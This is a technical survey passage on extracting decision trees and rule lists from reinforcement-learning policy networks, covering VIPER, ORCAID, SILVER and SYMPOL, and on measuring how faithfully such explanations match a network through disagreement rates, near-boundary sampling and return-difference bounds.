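Kohler and colleagues trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate larger networks on tasks ranging from CartPole to Atari games. The small policies were linear policies, axis-aligned trees, oblique trees and small ReLU networks. Earlier user studies had found axis-aligned trees easier to understand than the other three types. Trees also ranked as more readable than networks on the time measure. Networks sometimes ranked as more readable on the size measure, because a tree can be long even though each decision uses only one path. A small network can therefore be easier to read in full than a tree with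 a similar number of parameters.

No type of policy balanced readability and return best on every task. A small network did best on LunarLander, and a tree did best on Pong. On LunarLander, the policy could be simplified up to a point without reducing return. The number of inputs was by far the best predictor of how long a good policy took to compute, and none of the simple policies could solve Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 inputs.

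Monke and colleagues' exact tree for the forest data does badly by these measures. Making a single decision with the tree takes about as many multiplications as running the network, and the full tree is far longer. An exact conversion becomes readable only if the network has few regions or someone simplifies the result.

The measures have limits of their own. A processor multiplies by 30.83 about as fast as it compares two numbers, but a person doesn't, so computing time probably understates how much harder oblique tests are. Being able to work through a policy is also different from understanding it. Kohler and colleagues print a linear policy for MountainCar that fits in a dozen lines and calculates three scores:

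- left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- idle: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

A reader can easily calculate the action for a given state, but will find it much harder to see that the car stops pushing when it is moving fast to the right. The reader has to subtract the last score from the second to find that idling scores higher than pushing right when 0.558p + 14.355v exceeds 0.684. At position 0, that happens at velocities above about 0.048.

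### Same function, different computation

An exact tree agrees with the network on every input but need not compute the action in the same way. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls matching the outputs behavioural faithfulness and matching the computation explanatory faithfulness. An exact tree divides up the inputs, whereas explanatory faithfulness, according to *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), requires dividing the model into meaningful components.

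Monke and colleagues write that their trees have the same "inner" logic as the network. An unsimplified tree does retain some information about the hidden units, but its effective weights come from multiplying the layers' weights together, so it doesn't show what each layer computes.

An exact tree doesn't show where a network reuses a calculation, as two MountainCar networks illustrate. The first has a unit that computes max(0, p + 10v + 2), which is always on within the observation limits. Two units in the next layer subtract 1.7 and 2.5 from its output, so they switch on when p + 10v exceeds −0.3 and 0.5 respectively. The second network has a single hidden layer, with two units that compute max(0, p + 10v + 0.3) and max(0, p + 10v − 0.5). If the output weights are the same, both networks convert to the same tree within the observation limits, although only the first calculates p + 10v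 once and uses it twice.

This does not matter to an operator who runs the network unchanged but, as with the cancelling units, it matters to an engineer who edits it. Changing the velocity weight from 10 to 12 in the first network's shared unit moves both tests, while the same change to one unit in the second network moves only one. Further training also adjusts weights, so the two networks may develop differently even though they start with the same tree. *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that safety-critical uses require knowledge of the internal mechanism as well as the behaviour. This argument is most convincing for systems that people will keep editing or training.

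Seidel and Borghoff (2025), in *Deriving equivalent symbol-based decision models from feedforward neural networks*, try to keep the layers visible. They trace a decision backwards from the output and add a branch for each hidden unit that contributes enough to it. Each branch contains a smaller path for the units that feed it, and so on back to the inputs. This would distinguish the two MountainCar networks. The method is inexact because it leaves out contributions below a threshold. Seidel and Borghoff say that a stricter threshold gives clearer paths but lower accuracy, and they leave measuring agreement with the network to future work. Their paths are closer to the network's structure than an exact tree is, but although the title calls the models "equivalent", the paths are not guaranteed to match the network's actions.

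Matching every intermediate step would be a stronger safeguard than matching only the output. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on the inner workings of neural networks, illustrates this with two sorting programs, which are probably the same program if they must have the same memory contents after every step. But the article also describes replacement components that predict the model's internal values at each step and still use a different mechanism.

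Simplification can also remove the scores, which are part of the function the network computes. *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (2026) finds that networks can make almost perfect yes-or-no decisions while their scores differ considerably. For example, multiplying all three scores in the one-unit MountainCar network by 1,000 doesn't change the actions, so the same two-rule list describes both versions. But suppose a safety system takes over whenever the best score leads the next by less than 0.01. It would take over at every velocity below 0.011 with the original network, more than half of the range, but only between 0.00099 and 0.00101 with the rescaled one.

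## Fitting a smaller tree or rule list to the network

Nobody can simplify an exact tree by hand when it has millions of nodes, like the one Monke and colleagues computed for their forest data. People who need something shorter usually give up exactness and fit a tree to examples of the network's actions. Fitting requires only the network's actions on a set of inputs, so it also works for tanh networks and for networks that take images as input. The person fitting the tree can choose its size in advance. But the tree isn't guaranteed to pick the network's action on an input outside the examples, and a small tree may get some of the examples wrong too.

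### VIPER

The founding method comes from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They wanted controllers whose safety they could prove. Proofs about large networks were slow or impossible, so they planned to replace the network with a tree and run the tree instead. Their algorithm, VIPER, repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for several episodes and record the states it visits. In the first round this policy is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
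2. Ask the network for its action in each of these states, and add the answers to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new sample from the data, choosing states more often if a mistake there would be costly.
4. Fit a tree to the sample with CART, a standard algorithm that grows a tree one axis-aligned test at a time.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in validation.

The first two steps come from DAgger, an imitation method from 2011. A tree trained only on the network's own episodes has no examples of what to do after a mistake of its own, so one mistake can lead to more. DAgger runs the tree and adds the states it reaches to the training data, labelled with the network's actions. In Garrido-Merchán's LunarLander experiments, rule lists fitted in a single pass had returns between −467 and −240. Finer rules agreed with the network more often in states from the network's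 own episodes, but the lander still crashed. With DAgger, the return rose from −201 for the coarsest rules to 155 for the finest, compared with 221 for the network.

The third step is VIPER's own contribution. Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and following the network from then on, and let V(s) be the return from following the network throughout. VIPER gives each state the weight

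V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

which is the cost of making the worst possible choice there once. Suppose that a pole is upright and the two actions lead to returns of 180 and 179. The weight is 1. If the pole is about to fall and the returns are 180 and 20, the weight is 160, so the second state turns up 160 times as often in the sample.

If a network's training method doesn't estimate Q, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead. With two actions, the weight is about 4.6 when the network is 99% sure of its choice and about 0.4 when it is 60% sure. This weight measures the network's confidence, which may have little to do with how much the choice affects return.

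Bastani and colleagues justify the weighting with an example in which a policy's agreement with the network poorly predicts its return. In one version, an agent starts in the middle of a line of positions numbered from −9 to 9. A reward of 30 lies below position −8, and a reward of 29.5 lies at position 9. The network walks left to −8, then steps down. A policy that always goes left agrees with the network in nine of the ten positions it visits but gets no reward. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the network in nine of the ten positions it visits and collects 29.5.

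The example also shows a weakness in VIPER's weight. An agent that tries an unavailable action, such as stepping down at position −3, ends the episode with nothing, so the worst mistake reduces the return by 30 at every position from −8 to 8. VIPER would therefore give all these positions the same weight, although only position −8 separates the network from the policy that always goes left. "Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" describes VIPER as a heuristic, and the paper's mathematical guarantee on return applies to a version of the algorithm with a convex loss function, which rules out trees.

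In practice the weighting made trees much smaller. The table gives the smallest trees that reached a given score in the Atari game Pong, where 21 is a perfect score.

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Across the four tasks, the trees nearly always matched the network's return:

| Task | Nodes | Leaves | Tree's return | Network's return |
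|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, moving to the right | 3 | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 16 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 385 | 21 | 21 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,757 | 4,879 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The HalfCheetah tree keeps 96% of the return, so it is usable as a controller, but it has 4,879 rules, each setting the torques at six joints, which is too many to read. The cart-pole tree has only one test, on one of the four inputs. This shows that the task is easy, but not that the network also ignores the other three inputs, which would be unlikely for a network trained with all four.

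Bastani and colleagues report returns but no agreement rates, so their results are little evidence of whether the trees match the network's decision boundary. In Atari Pong, the network takes the screen as input, while the tree takes measurements of the ball and the player's paddle. Two screens that differ only in the opponent's position therefore give the tree the same input, even if the network treats them differently. In the simplified game, the tree scored perfectly in 50 test games but had a fault that the network did not share. When the ball started near the edge, the tree's paddle moved back and forth and could miss it.

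VIPER's weighting makes the tree smaller by giving little weight to the parts of the decision boundary where the choice of action hardly affects the return. This is sensible if the tree will replace the network as the controller, but someone who wants to know where the network changes its action may need those parts.

### The price of axis-aligned tests

A simple example shows how much fidelity a tree can lose because CART's tests are axis-aligned. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₀ and x₁, each between 0 and 1, and takes action A if x₀ + x₁ is less than 1 and action B otherwise. Suppose also that a tree divides the unit square into a 10 by 10 grid and chooses one action for each cell. The network's boundary runs diagonally through ten cells and cuts each of them in half, so the tree is wrong on half of each of these cells whichever action it chooses. Each cell covers 1% of the square,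 so the tree disagrees with the network on 10 × 0.5% = 5% of the inputs.

A B by B grid has B diagonal cells, each with area 1/B² and error half that, so the total disagreement is 1/(2B).

| Tests | Disagreement | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 grid | 5% | 19 |
| 100 by 100 grid | 0.5% | 199 |
| One oblique test, x₀ + x₁ < 1 | 0 | 2 |

The leaf counts assume that the tree merges neighbouring cells with the same action into tall rectangles. Letting the thresholds lie off the grid reduces the disagreement a little. It falls to 1/(4B) if the tree cuts the square into B columns and sets each column's threshold at the height where the boundary crosses the middle of the column. Reducing the disagreement tenfold still requires ten times as many leaves.

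Garrido-Merchán's theorem gives the same 1/B rate for any number of inputs, each cut into B intervals. The best rule list disagrees with the network on at most a fraction C/B of inputs, for some constant C, because errors can occur only in cells that touch the boundary, and these form a layer with thickness proportional to 1/B. For a flat oblique boundary and evenly spread inputs, the disagreement is also at least c/B, for another constant c, because the boundary passes close to the centre of many cells and leaves a sizeable piece of each on the wrong side.

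The upper limit holds only if the boundary has finite size and the visited states are spread out smoothly. MountainCar violates the second condition slightly, because every episode starts at a velocity of exactly zero. The limit applies to the best possible list, which a fitting algorithm may not find.

The theorem's bound on the number of rules matters most for readability. According to the study's abstract, an oblique boundary with d inputs needs at least B^(d−1) rules. However, the proof counts the grid cells that the boundary passes through, and one rule can cover several cells, so the number of rules needed can be smaller. Suppose that a network has four inputs but its boundary is still x₀ + x₁ = 1. With B = 10, the boundary passes through 1,000 cells, but the 19-leaf tree above works just as well because it can ignore the other two inputs.

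If the boundary slopes in every direction, the number of leaves a tree needs does grow exponentially with the number of inputs. One example is the boundary x₀ + x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 2 with B = 10, where each cell gets the action that is right for most of it and ties go to action A. On the action A side, 670 cells sit at the outer corners of the staircase. Any box that contains two of these cells also contains a cell assigned to action B, so each needs its own leaf. The same reasoning gives at least 75 leaves for three inputs and 10 for two. The exponent therefore depends on how many inputs the boundary involves, which may be fewer than the network has.

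Garrido-Merchán also tested rule lists on trained networks. On CartPole, with 15 networks and six grid resolutions from 2 to 12 intervals, the lists' average return was 78.5 points lower than that of CART trees and 76.2 points lower than that of VIPER trees. The lists did not outperform the trees for any of the 15 networks. All three methods used DAgger, so the small difference between CART and VIPER suggests that VIPER's weighting of states by how much a wrong action could reduce return added little on this task.

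Resolution, the number of intervals per input, had a large effect that the average doesn't show. With 12 intervals, the rule list had a return of 479.6, 7.5 points below the network in a paired comparison. With three intervals, it had about 34 rules and still reached 473.3. The return dipped at four intervals, apparently because the thresholds were poorly placed relative to the decision boundary. But when the study took its thresholds from the split points a tree would choose, the lists did even worse on CartPole, by 47.6 points on average. Garrido-Merchán's explanation is that a tree can reuse one test for many leaves, while a rule list has to repeat the condition in every rule that needs it.

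### Oblique rules for continuous actions

The obvious response to the staircase problem is to fit oblique tests. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) does this for policies with continuous actions, such as a force or a torque. Each leaf of its tree holds a linear formula for the action, so the tree has the same form as an exact tree of a ReLU network, though with far fewer leaves.

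The method runs the network and groups the visited states into clusters. It then picks clusters at random, adds noise to their centres and computes the network's action at each resulting point. Agents spend much of their time in a few situations, and this sampling stops those situations from dominating the fit. It also fits the tree to a different distribution of inputs from the one the agent encounters.

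To choose a split, the algorithm tries many random hyperplanes. For each one, it fits a linear formula to the data on each side and measures the remaining squared error. It takes the best candidate and, if the error is still too large, improves it with an evolutionary search. Afterwards, it drops inputs that barely affect a formula and merges neighbouring leaves if one formula fits both nearly as well as two separate formulas do. The whole procedure runs inside a DAgger loop.

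For MountainCar with continuous actions, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues obtain two rules that together perform as well as the network. With position p and velocity v rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the first rule sets the force to 0.8p + 0.4 and the second to 0.6p − 0.5v − 0.9. The first force is always positive, which pushes the car right, and the second is always negative, which pushes it left.

This is more complex than "two rules" suggests. The first rule applies if any of three linear conditions holds, and the second applies if none does. An equivalent tree would have at least three paths to the first formula. The paper's own measure of size is more informative than the number of rules. It adds the number of non-zero coefficients in the conditions (5), the number of times the rules use a condition (6), and the number of non-zero coefficients in the formulas (5), for a total of 16.

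ORCAID was compared on nine control tasks with CART trees, with RuleFit, which combines many rules into one weighted sum, and with Cubist, which also puts linear formulas in its rules but uses axis-aligned conditions. The CART trees were trained with DAgger, which makes them a version of VIPER without the cost weighting. ORCAID's returns were at least as good as the others' except on HalfCheetah, where Cubist's was slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. CART and RuleFit sometimes achieved less than 75% of the network's return. Cubist came closest on both return and squared error, but its models were always larger.

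These results support using oblique tests when the aim is a small model with a high return. They also show that high accuracy doesn't guarantee a high return, because small errors in the action can add up over an episode. On the double pendulum, where a slight error can topple the poles, Cubist's return varied widely from run to run. Six language models usually rated the oblique rules as more interpretable than CART trees or Cubist rules, but the paper leaves a survey of human readers to future work, so it is not yet known whether people find the oblique rules easier to read.

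### Regression on boundary points

Most fitting methods learn the boundary indirectly, from examples on either side of it. *From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) introduces SILVER, which looks for points on the boundary and fits a line or flat surface through them.

SILVER first calculates Shapley values, which give each state a list of contributions to the network's output, one for each input. It groups these lists into as many clusters as there are actions, then finds states whose lists lie midway between two cluster centres. It treats these states as boundary points and fits a linear formula to them.

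For a CartPole network trained with DQN, the resulting rule pushes left if

−0.5x − 0.687ẋ − 1.09θ − θ̇ − 0.018 > 0,

where x is the cart's position, θ the pole's angle, and ẋ and θ̇ their rates of change. This rule, and similar ones for networks trained with PPO and A2C, reached the maximum return of 500 in all ten test episodes. But Li and colleagues don't report how often the rules and the networks chose the same action.

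The MountainCar rules are easy to check by hand. Each pushes left if the formula is positive and right otherwise.

| Training method | Formula | Behaviour within MountainCar's limits |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.013p − v + 0.0033 | pushes left below a velocity threshold between −0.012 and 0.011, depending on position |
| PPO | 0.35p − v − 0.3 | always pushes right |
| A2C | 0.003p − v − 0.12 | always pushes right |

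The DQN rule roughly pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. The PPO and A2C formulas are negative for every position and velocity the car can have, so the car would always push right and never reach the flag. Yet Li and colleagues report that these two rules did better than the networks. Either the printed coefficients contain errors or the tested rules used inputs on a different scale, so a reader can't learn anything about the networks from the two formulas as printed.

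The method's reasoning also has a gap, because a state midway between two clusters of Shapley values isn't necessarily one where the network is undecided. Repeated halving finds undecided states more directly. In the one-unit MountainCar network, the car pushes left at v = 0 and right at v = 0.01. Checking the action at the midpoint, and keeping the half in which the action changes, locates the boundary to within 0.00001 after ten checks.

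Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extend the method to Atari games with many actions. In these games, a state can lie near several clusters at once, so they label each supposed boundary point with the network's action there and fit trees or regressions to the labels. The method finds one point for each pair of actions, which gives 36 points for the nine actions of MsPacman and 153 for the 18 actions of RoadRunner. This is very little data for describing a policy with 16 inputs.

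The fitted models are also hard to read because their inputs are 16 numbers with no known meaning, which a network produces by compressing the screen. A typical test is whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. One of the models, a linear regression, predicts the action's code number and rounds it down, which treats action 6 as lying between actions 5 and 7 even though the order of the codes has no real meaning.

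Qian and colleagues measured how often simpler models chose the same action as the network. In MsPacman, a logistic regression matched the PPO network in 82.9% of states but scored poorly. In RoadRunner, a tree matched the DQN network in only 54.7% of states but scored higher than the network. The tree may be worth using as a controller, but it chooses a different action from the network almost half the time. They also asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to work out which action a MsPacman tree would take. This tests whether people can understand the tree, but doesn't measure its agreement with the network.

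### Pruning a fitted tree

Pruning can shorten a fitted tree that is still too long, and its effect on the tree's agreement with the network depends on the pruning criterion.

CART may split a group of states because the split makes one side purer, even though both sides end up with the same majority action. Merging two such leaves makes the tree smaller without changing any of its actions.

Other cuts trade agreement for length. A common criterion minimises the error rate plus a penalty α for every leaf. In the unit-square example, a tree with n columns has 2n leaves and an error of 1/(4n), so the quantity to minimise is

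1/(4n) + 2αn.

The minimum is at n = √(1/(8α)) columns, where α is the penalty per leaf. With a penalty of 0.005, the best tree of this kind has 5 columns, 10 leaves and an error of 5%. With a penalty of 0.00005, it has 50 columns, 100 leaves and an error of 0.5%. The network is the same in both cases, so the difference between 10 rules and 100 comes only from the author's choice of penalty.

ORCAID's merging step is similar, but it uses a limit on the squared error instead of a penalty. By default, the limit for merged leaves is twice the error at which the tree stops splitting, so merging can lose some of the accuracy gained by splitting.

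A third criterion is return. Garrido-Merchán adds, reorders and deletes rules, and keeps a change only if the return rises by a set margin. On a key-and-door task, this sometimes made the rules disagree with the network more often. Pruning by return can remove a rule that describes the network correctly because the network's behaviour there was useless or harmful. Anyone who prunes an explanation should therefore measure its agreement with the network again afterwards.

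### Training the tree directly

If a tree will replace the network anyway, training the network first may be unnecessary, as Marton, Grams and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. Distillation, which fits a simpler model to a trained one, loses information because training optimises the network, but people then use a tree that only approximates it. The paper's method, SYMPOL, trains an axis-aligned tree by reinforcement learning from the start, so people read the same policy that was optimised for reward.

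However, training a tree directly is often much harder than training it to imitate a network. Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER on cart-pole with fitted Q-iteration, which they used to retrain a tree policy at every step without a finished network to copy. The fitted Q-iteration policy had a return of 104.3 after 200,000 episodes, whereas VIPER's trees reached 200.

Trees are hard to train the way networks are, through many small changes to the weights, each in the direction that seems to raise the return. Moving a tree's threshold from v = 0.001 to v = 0.0011 has no effect unless a recorded state lies between the two values, so there is usually no direction to follow. SYMPOL avoids this problem by choosing actions with ordinary yes-or-no tests but calculating the adjustments as if the tests were smooth.

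A leaf also has to give one action to many different states, and the best action depends on which of them occur. Suppose a MountainCar leaf covers every state with a position above 0.2. If the rest of the tree builds up speed, the car arrives fast and should keep pushing right, but if the rest of the tree is still poor, the car arrives slowly and may do better to roll back and gather speed. Each change elsewhere in the tree can therefore make this leaf's action wrong. Because a small tree can't tell relevant states apart, it breaks an assumption of standard training methods.

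Mastikhina and colleagues present evidence that small networks also have trouble collecting good data, and a tree with a few leaves is likely to face the same problem. An over-parameterised network can therefore be a useful teacher even if a small tree can express what it has learned.

When direct training succeeds, fidelity is not in question, because the tree is the policy and every rule describes what the agent will do. But if an operator continues to run a network, a tree trained separately on the same task is a second policy, and its rules need not match the network's choices. Liu's two CartPole agents, which differed only in their random seed, show how much separately trained policies can differ.

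## Measuring where the explanation and the network disagree

A fitted tree comes with no guarantee outside its training examples, so anyone who relies on it has to measure how often it departs from the network. If E(x) is the explanation's action on input x and N(x) is the network's, the disagreement rate under an input distribution μ is

ε(μ) = P(E(x) ≠ N(x)), with x drawn from μ.

Fidelity is one minus the disagreement rate, and neither figure means much unless the input distribution μ is known. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) includes this distribution in the definition and uses separate inputs to fit and evaluate an explanation.

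### One explanation, six disagreement rates

The one-unit MountainCar network pushes right if the velocity exceeds 0.001 and left otherwise. Suppose someone explains it with this rule list:

1. If the position is between −0.9 and −0.4 and the velocity is at most 0.006, push left.
2. Otherwise, if the velocity is above 0.001, push right.
3. Otherwise, push left.

The list and the network differ only in a rectangle where the position is between −0.9 and −0.4 and the velocity is between 0.001 and 0.006. The rectangle covers just under 1% of the observation space, so the list has 99% fidelity on evenly spread inputs. Its fidelity is very different on other choices of input.

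| Inputs | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|
| States in which episodes start | 0% |
| The whole observation space, sampled evenly | 1% |
| States the network visits, starting from −0.6 | about 2% |
| Velocities within 0.005 of the decision boundary | 14% |
| States the explanation visits, starting from −0.6 | about 37% |
| Velocities within 0.005 of the boundary, positions from −0.9 to −0.4 | 50% |

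From a start at −0.6, the car controlled by the network gathers speed over several swings and reaches the flag after about 155 steps, only three of which fall in the rectangle. Under the explanation, the car rolls left, then returns at a speed of no more than about 0.0051. That is too slow to leave the region where rule 1 applies, so the car keeps pushing left and rocks in place until the episode ends. It spends more than a third of its time in states where the network would have pushed right. The car gets stuck this way when it starts to the left of about −0.589, which is roughly one start in twenty. From other starts, it exceeds 0.006 and leaves the region.

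If the network stays in control and people only read the explanation, it is natural to measure disagreement on the states the network visits. If the explanation is going to replace the network, the states reached when the explanation chooses the actions matter more. Garrido-Merchán also distinguishes between the states the network visits when it samples its actions and those it visits when it takes the argmax. The same rule list can have different disagreement rates on these two sets of states.

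Burger shows why a low overall disagreement rate can coexist with a high local one. The overall rate is the average of the rates in each region of the input space, weighted by how often inputs fall in that region. In the MountainCar example, velocities within 0.005 of the boundary make up about 7% of the space and have a disagreement rate of 14%. The other 93% has a rate of zero, so the overall rate is 1%.

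### Sampling near the boundary

In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) measure disagreement only among inputs within some distance τ of the original network's decision boundary. They study whether image and language classifiers can be split into smaller parts, but the measure can be used for any replacement for a network. They argue that overall accuracy is too weak a test, because two models can have similar accuracy and quite different boundaries.

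*AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) explains an image classifier's decisions with scorecards that award points for visible parts, such as a school bus's windows and wheels. On a balanced test, the scorecards agreed with the classifier about 99% of the time, but most of the negative images were easy. When the negative images came from the five classes most similar according to the classifier, agreement fell to 67% for beagles and 85% for school buses, where guessing would score 50%.

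Burger found a similar pattern with a small network trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points. Burger picked 50 points where the network was almost undecided and fitted a simple model around each. The mean squared difference between the network's probabilities and the simple model's was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.1094 close to the chosen point.

Distance to the boundary is hard to calculate when there are many inputs, so Lee and colleagues instead use the score margin, the gap between the highest score and the next. They assume that a small margin means the boundary is close. This fails badly for the one-unit MountainCar network. Its score for left is 0.001, and the other two scores are zero at any velocity of zero or less. The margin is therefore 0.001 even at a velocity of −0.07, as far from the boundary as the car can get. If we count every state with a margin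 of at most 0.005 as close, we include 54% of the observation space, and the near-boundary disagreement rate drops from 14% to under 2%. Lee and colleagues state a theorem that the margin-based estimate approaches the distance-based rate as the sample grows, but in the proof they treat the inputs with small margins and the inputs near the boundary as the same set.

Repeated halving, which closes in on a point where the action changes, avoids the problem. Lee and colleagues also use it to generate test inputs. One can then compare the explanation with the network on either side of that point. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to use queries this way. For optimal policies with sufficiently regular boundaries, the difficulty of reconstructing the policy from queries depends on the shape of the boundary,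 not on the number of states.

Sampling around the network's boundary still misses some errors. In an earlier example, adding the rule "if position is 0.5 or more, push left" to a correct list created a mismatch at high velocities, far from anywhere the network changes its action. That mismatch begins at a boundary of the explanation, so a test should sample around both boundaries. The explanation's boundary is easy to find because its rules contain the thresholds.

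### Whether 99% agreement makes a tree exact

Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, studied how well people could predict an agent's actions from a decision tree. The policies were randomly generated logical functions for moving around a 20 by 20 maze, not trained networks. For each tree, the researchers drew 10,000 states uniformly at random and held out a tenth for testing. They accepted only trees that matched the policy in at least 99% of test states, and wrote "we do not consider them to be approximations".

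Their trees were probably exact. The maze has at most 400 states, so the 9,000 training draws included each state more than 22 times on average, and the chance of missing any state was negligible. The tree could tell all the states apart by their coordinates and had no depth limit, so it could reproduce every training label. The 99% threshold alone would not have guaranteed exactness, because it allowed errors in up to four of the 400 states, and one of those could have been the only way through a wall. Checking all 400 states would have shown directly whether the trees were exact.

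When a network has continuous inputs, no sample can include every state, so random testing can only bound the disagreement rate under the distribution that produced the tests. If *n* independent samples contain no disagreement, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A thousand samples with no disagreement are therefore still consistent with a rate of up to about 0.3%, and all of those disagreements could lie along the decision boundary.

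Samples from a policy's episodes are not independent, because consecutive states are nearly the same. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fits trees to 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes and reports fidelity on 20,000 held-out pairs. If those 20,000 pairs were independent and showed no disagreements, the disagreement rate would be below 0.015% with 95% confidence. But if they come from the same episodes as the training pairs, many of them have a near-copy in the training data, so holding out whole episodes is a stricter test.

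A high score can also come from an easy comparison. If a network pushes right in 99% of the test states, the single rule "push right" has 99% fidelity. Burger therefore compares an explanation's error with that of a simple reference, using the formula

skill = 1 − (error of the explanation) / (error of the reference).

A skill of one means perfect agreement, and zero means no improvement on the reference. Measured against a constant prediction, Burger's fitted models had a skill of 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.258 near the chosen points. Burger uses squared differences in probability, but the formula works equally well with disagreement rates. With "always push left" as the reference, the MountainCar rule list has a skill of 0.98 over the whole space and 0.72 within 0.005 of the boundary.

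### Why return is not a measure of fidelity

Two policies that always choose the same action have the same return, apart from chance, so a clear difference in return means that they disagree somewhere. Policies with equal returns may still disagree often.

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) compares trees with the networks they were fitted to. On LunarLander the tree's average return was 233 and the network's was 149. On HalfCheetah the tree's was 5,023 and the network's was 8,898. With gaps this large, neither tree can be a close copy of its network. On MountainCar the returns were −102 and −101, so the tree could be a near-perfect copy or a different policy that reaches the flag just as quickly. Returns can hide a lot of disagreement. The RoadRunner tree of Qian and colleagues outscored its network but matched it in only 54.7% of states.

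A rule list can also agree with the network in most states and still earn a much lower return. Garrido-Merchán's coarsest rule list for CartPole has nine clauses and pushes towards the side the pole is leaning. It chose the network's action in about 90% of held-out states, but its return was about 210, compared with about 490 for the network. Each wrong push tilts the pole a little further, and the errors add up over a long episode.

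A single error can give an explanation the worst possible return even when its fidelity is high. Suppose an agent first chooses between two doors. Behind one it receives a reward of R at every step forever, including the first, and behind the other it receives −R. The network chooses the good door, and the explanation chooses the bad one but agrees with the network in every later state. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the first state has a weight of 1 − γ, or 1%, in the network's discounted visits, so the explanation has 99% fidelity.

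*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) measures performance and fidelity separately on a balancing task. The performance measures are the share of episodes in which the tree maintains balance for 1,000 steps and the average return over 50 episodes. The fidelity measures compare the tree's torques with the network's, using their mean squared difference and a correlation score. The squared difference replaces a disagreement rate because the network's actions are continuous, and the tree's few fixed torques would almost never match them exactly.

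### The most return that disagreement can cost

Garrido-Merchán proves a limit on the difference in return between an explanation and a network that takes its argmax action. Let R be the largest possible size of a single reward, and let ε be the disagreement rate weighted by the network's discounted visits. The returns J(N) and J(E) then satisfy

|J(N) − J(E)| ≤ 2Rε/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and a disagreement rate of 1%, the limit is 2R × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 200R. Every policy's return lies between −R/(1 − γ) = −100R and R/(1 − γ) = 100R, so any two returns already differ by at most 200R. A 1% disagreement rate therefore guarantees nothing about return at this discount factor.

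In the two-door example, the network's return is 100R and the explanation's is −100R. The difference is 200R, which equals the formula's bound, so a better guarantee needs more information than the disagreement rate.

That information comes from an identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002. Let V(s) be the return from following the explanation from state s onwards, and let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a first and then following the explanation. The advantage of the action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is positive if departing from the explanation once, by taking action a in state s, would raise the return.

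Now suppose that the network controls the agent for the first *t* steps and then hands over to the explanation. Handing over one step later changes the expected return by γᵗ times the average advantage of the network's action at step *t*. If the handover comes at the very start, the return is J(E), and as the handover moves later the return approaches J(N). Adding up all the changes, and grouping them by state, gives

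J(N) − J(E) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σₛ d(s) A(s, N(s)),

where d(s) is the weight of state s in the network's discounted visits.

If the explanation and the network choose the same action in a state, the advantage there is zero, so only the states where they disagree contribute. The worst-case limit assumes that the advantage in each of these states is as large as it can possibly be, which is 2R/(1 − γ). Garrido-Merchán's advantage-gap certificate uses the actual advantages instead:

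|J(N) − J(E)| ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) Σ d(s) |A(s, N(s))|, summed over the states where they disagree.

If the disagreements have a total weight of 5%, each changes the return by 0.01, and γ = 0.99, the certificate limits the difference in return to 0.05 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 0.05. The worst-case limit for the same disagreement rate is 1,000R.

### The key-and-door experiment

Garrido-Merchán tested both limits on a small two-room grid world. The agent must pick up a key in the left room, unlock a door and reach a goal in the right room. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 at each step, and γ is 0.99. Only 16,944 states are reachable, so a computer can list them all and calculate every return, visit weight and advantage without sampling.

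The study trained 15 networks until their argmax policies succeeded at least 95% of the time, and stopped another 15 early, while they still made many mistakes. It fitted a rule list to each network, then edited the lists to raise their return. No edit raised the return of the lists for the fully trained networks, so those lists stayed the same. The table gives averages that leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

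| Rule list | Disagreement rate | Worst-case limit | Certificate | Actual difference in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained network | 5.0% | 994 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Early-stopped network, before editing | 29.2% | 5,780 | 0.739 | 0.366 |
| Early-stopped network, after editing | 31.5% | 6,240 | 0.573 | 0.573 |

For the fully trained networks, the median certificate over the 15 seeds was about 13,700 times tighter than the worst-case limit. It equalled the actual difference in return because all the advantages had the same sign. Wherever a list chose a different action from its network, the list's action was at least as good. For the unedited lists in the second row, some of the different actions helped and others hurt. These effects partly cancel in the actual return, but the certificate adds up their sizes.

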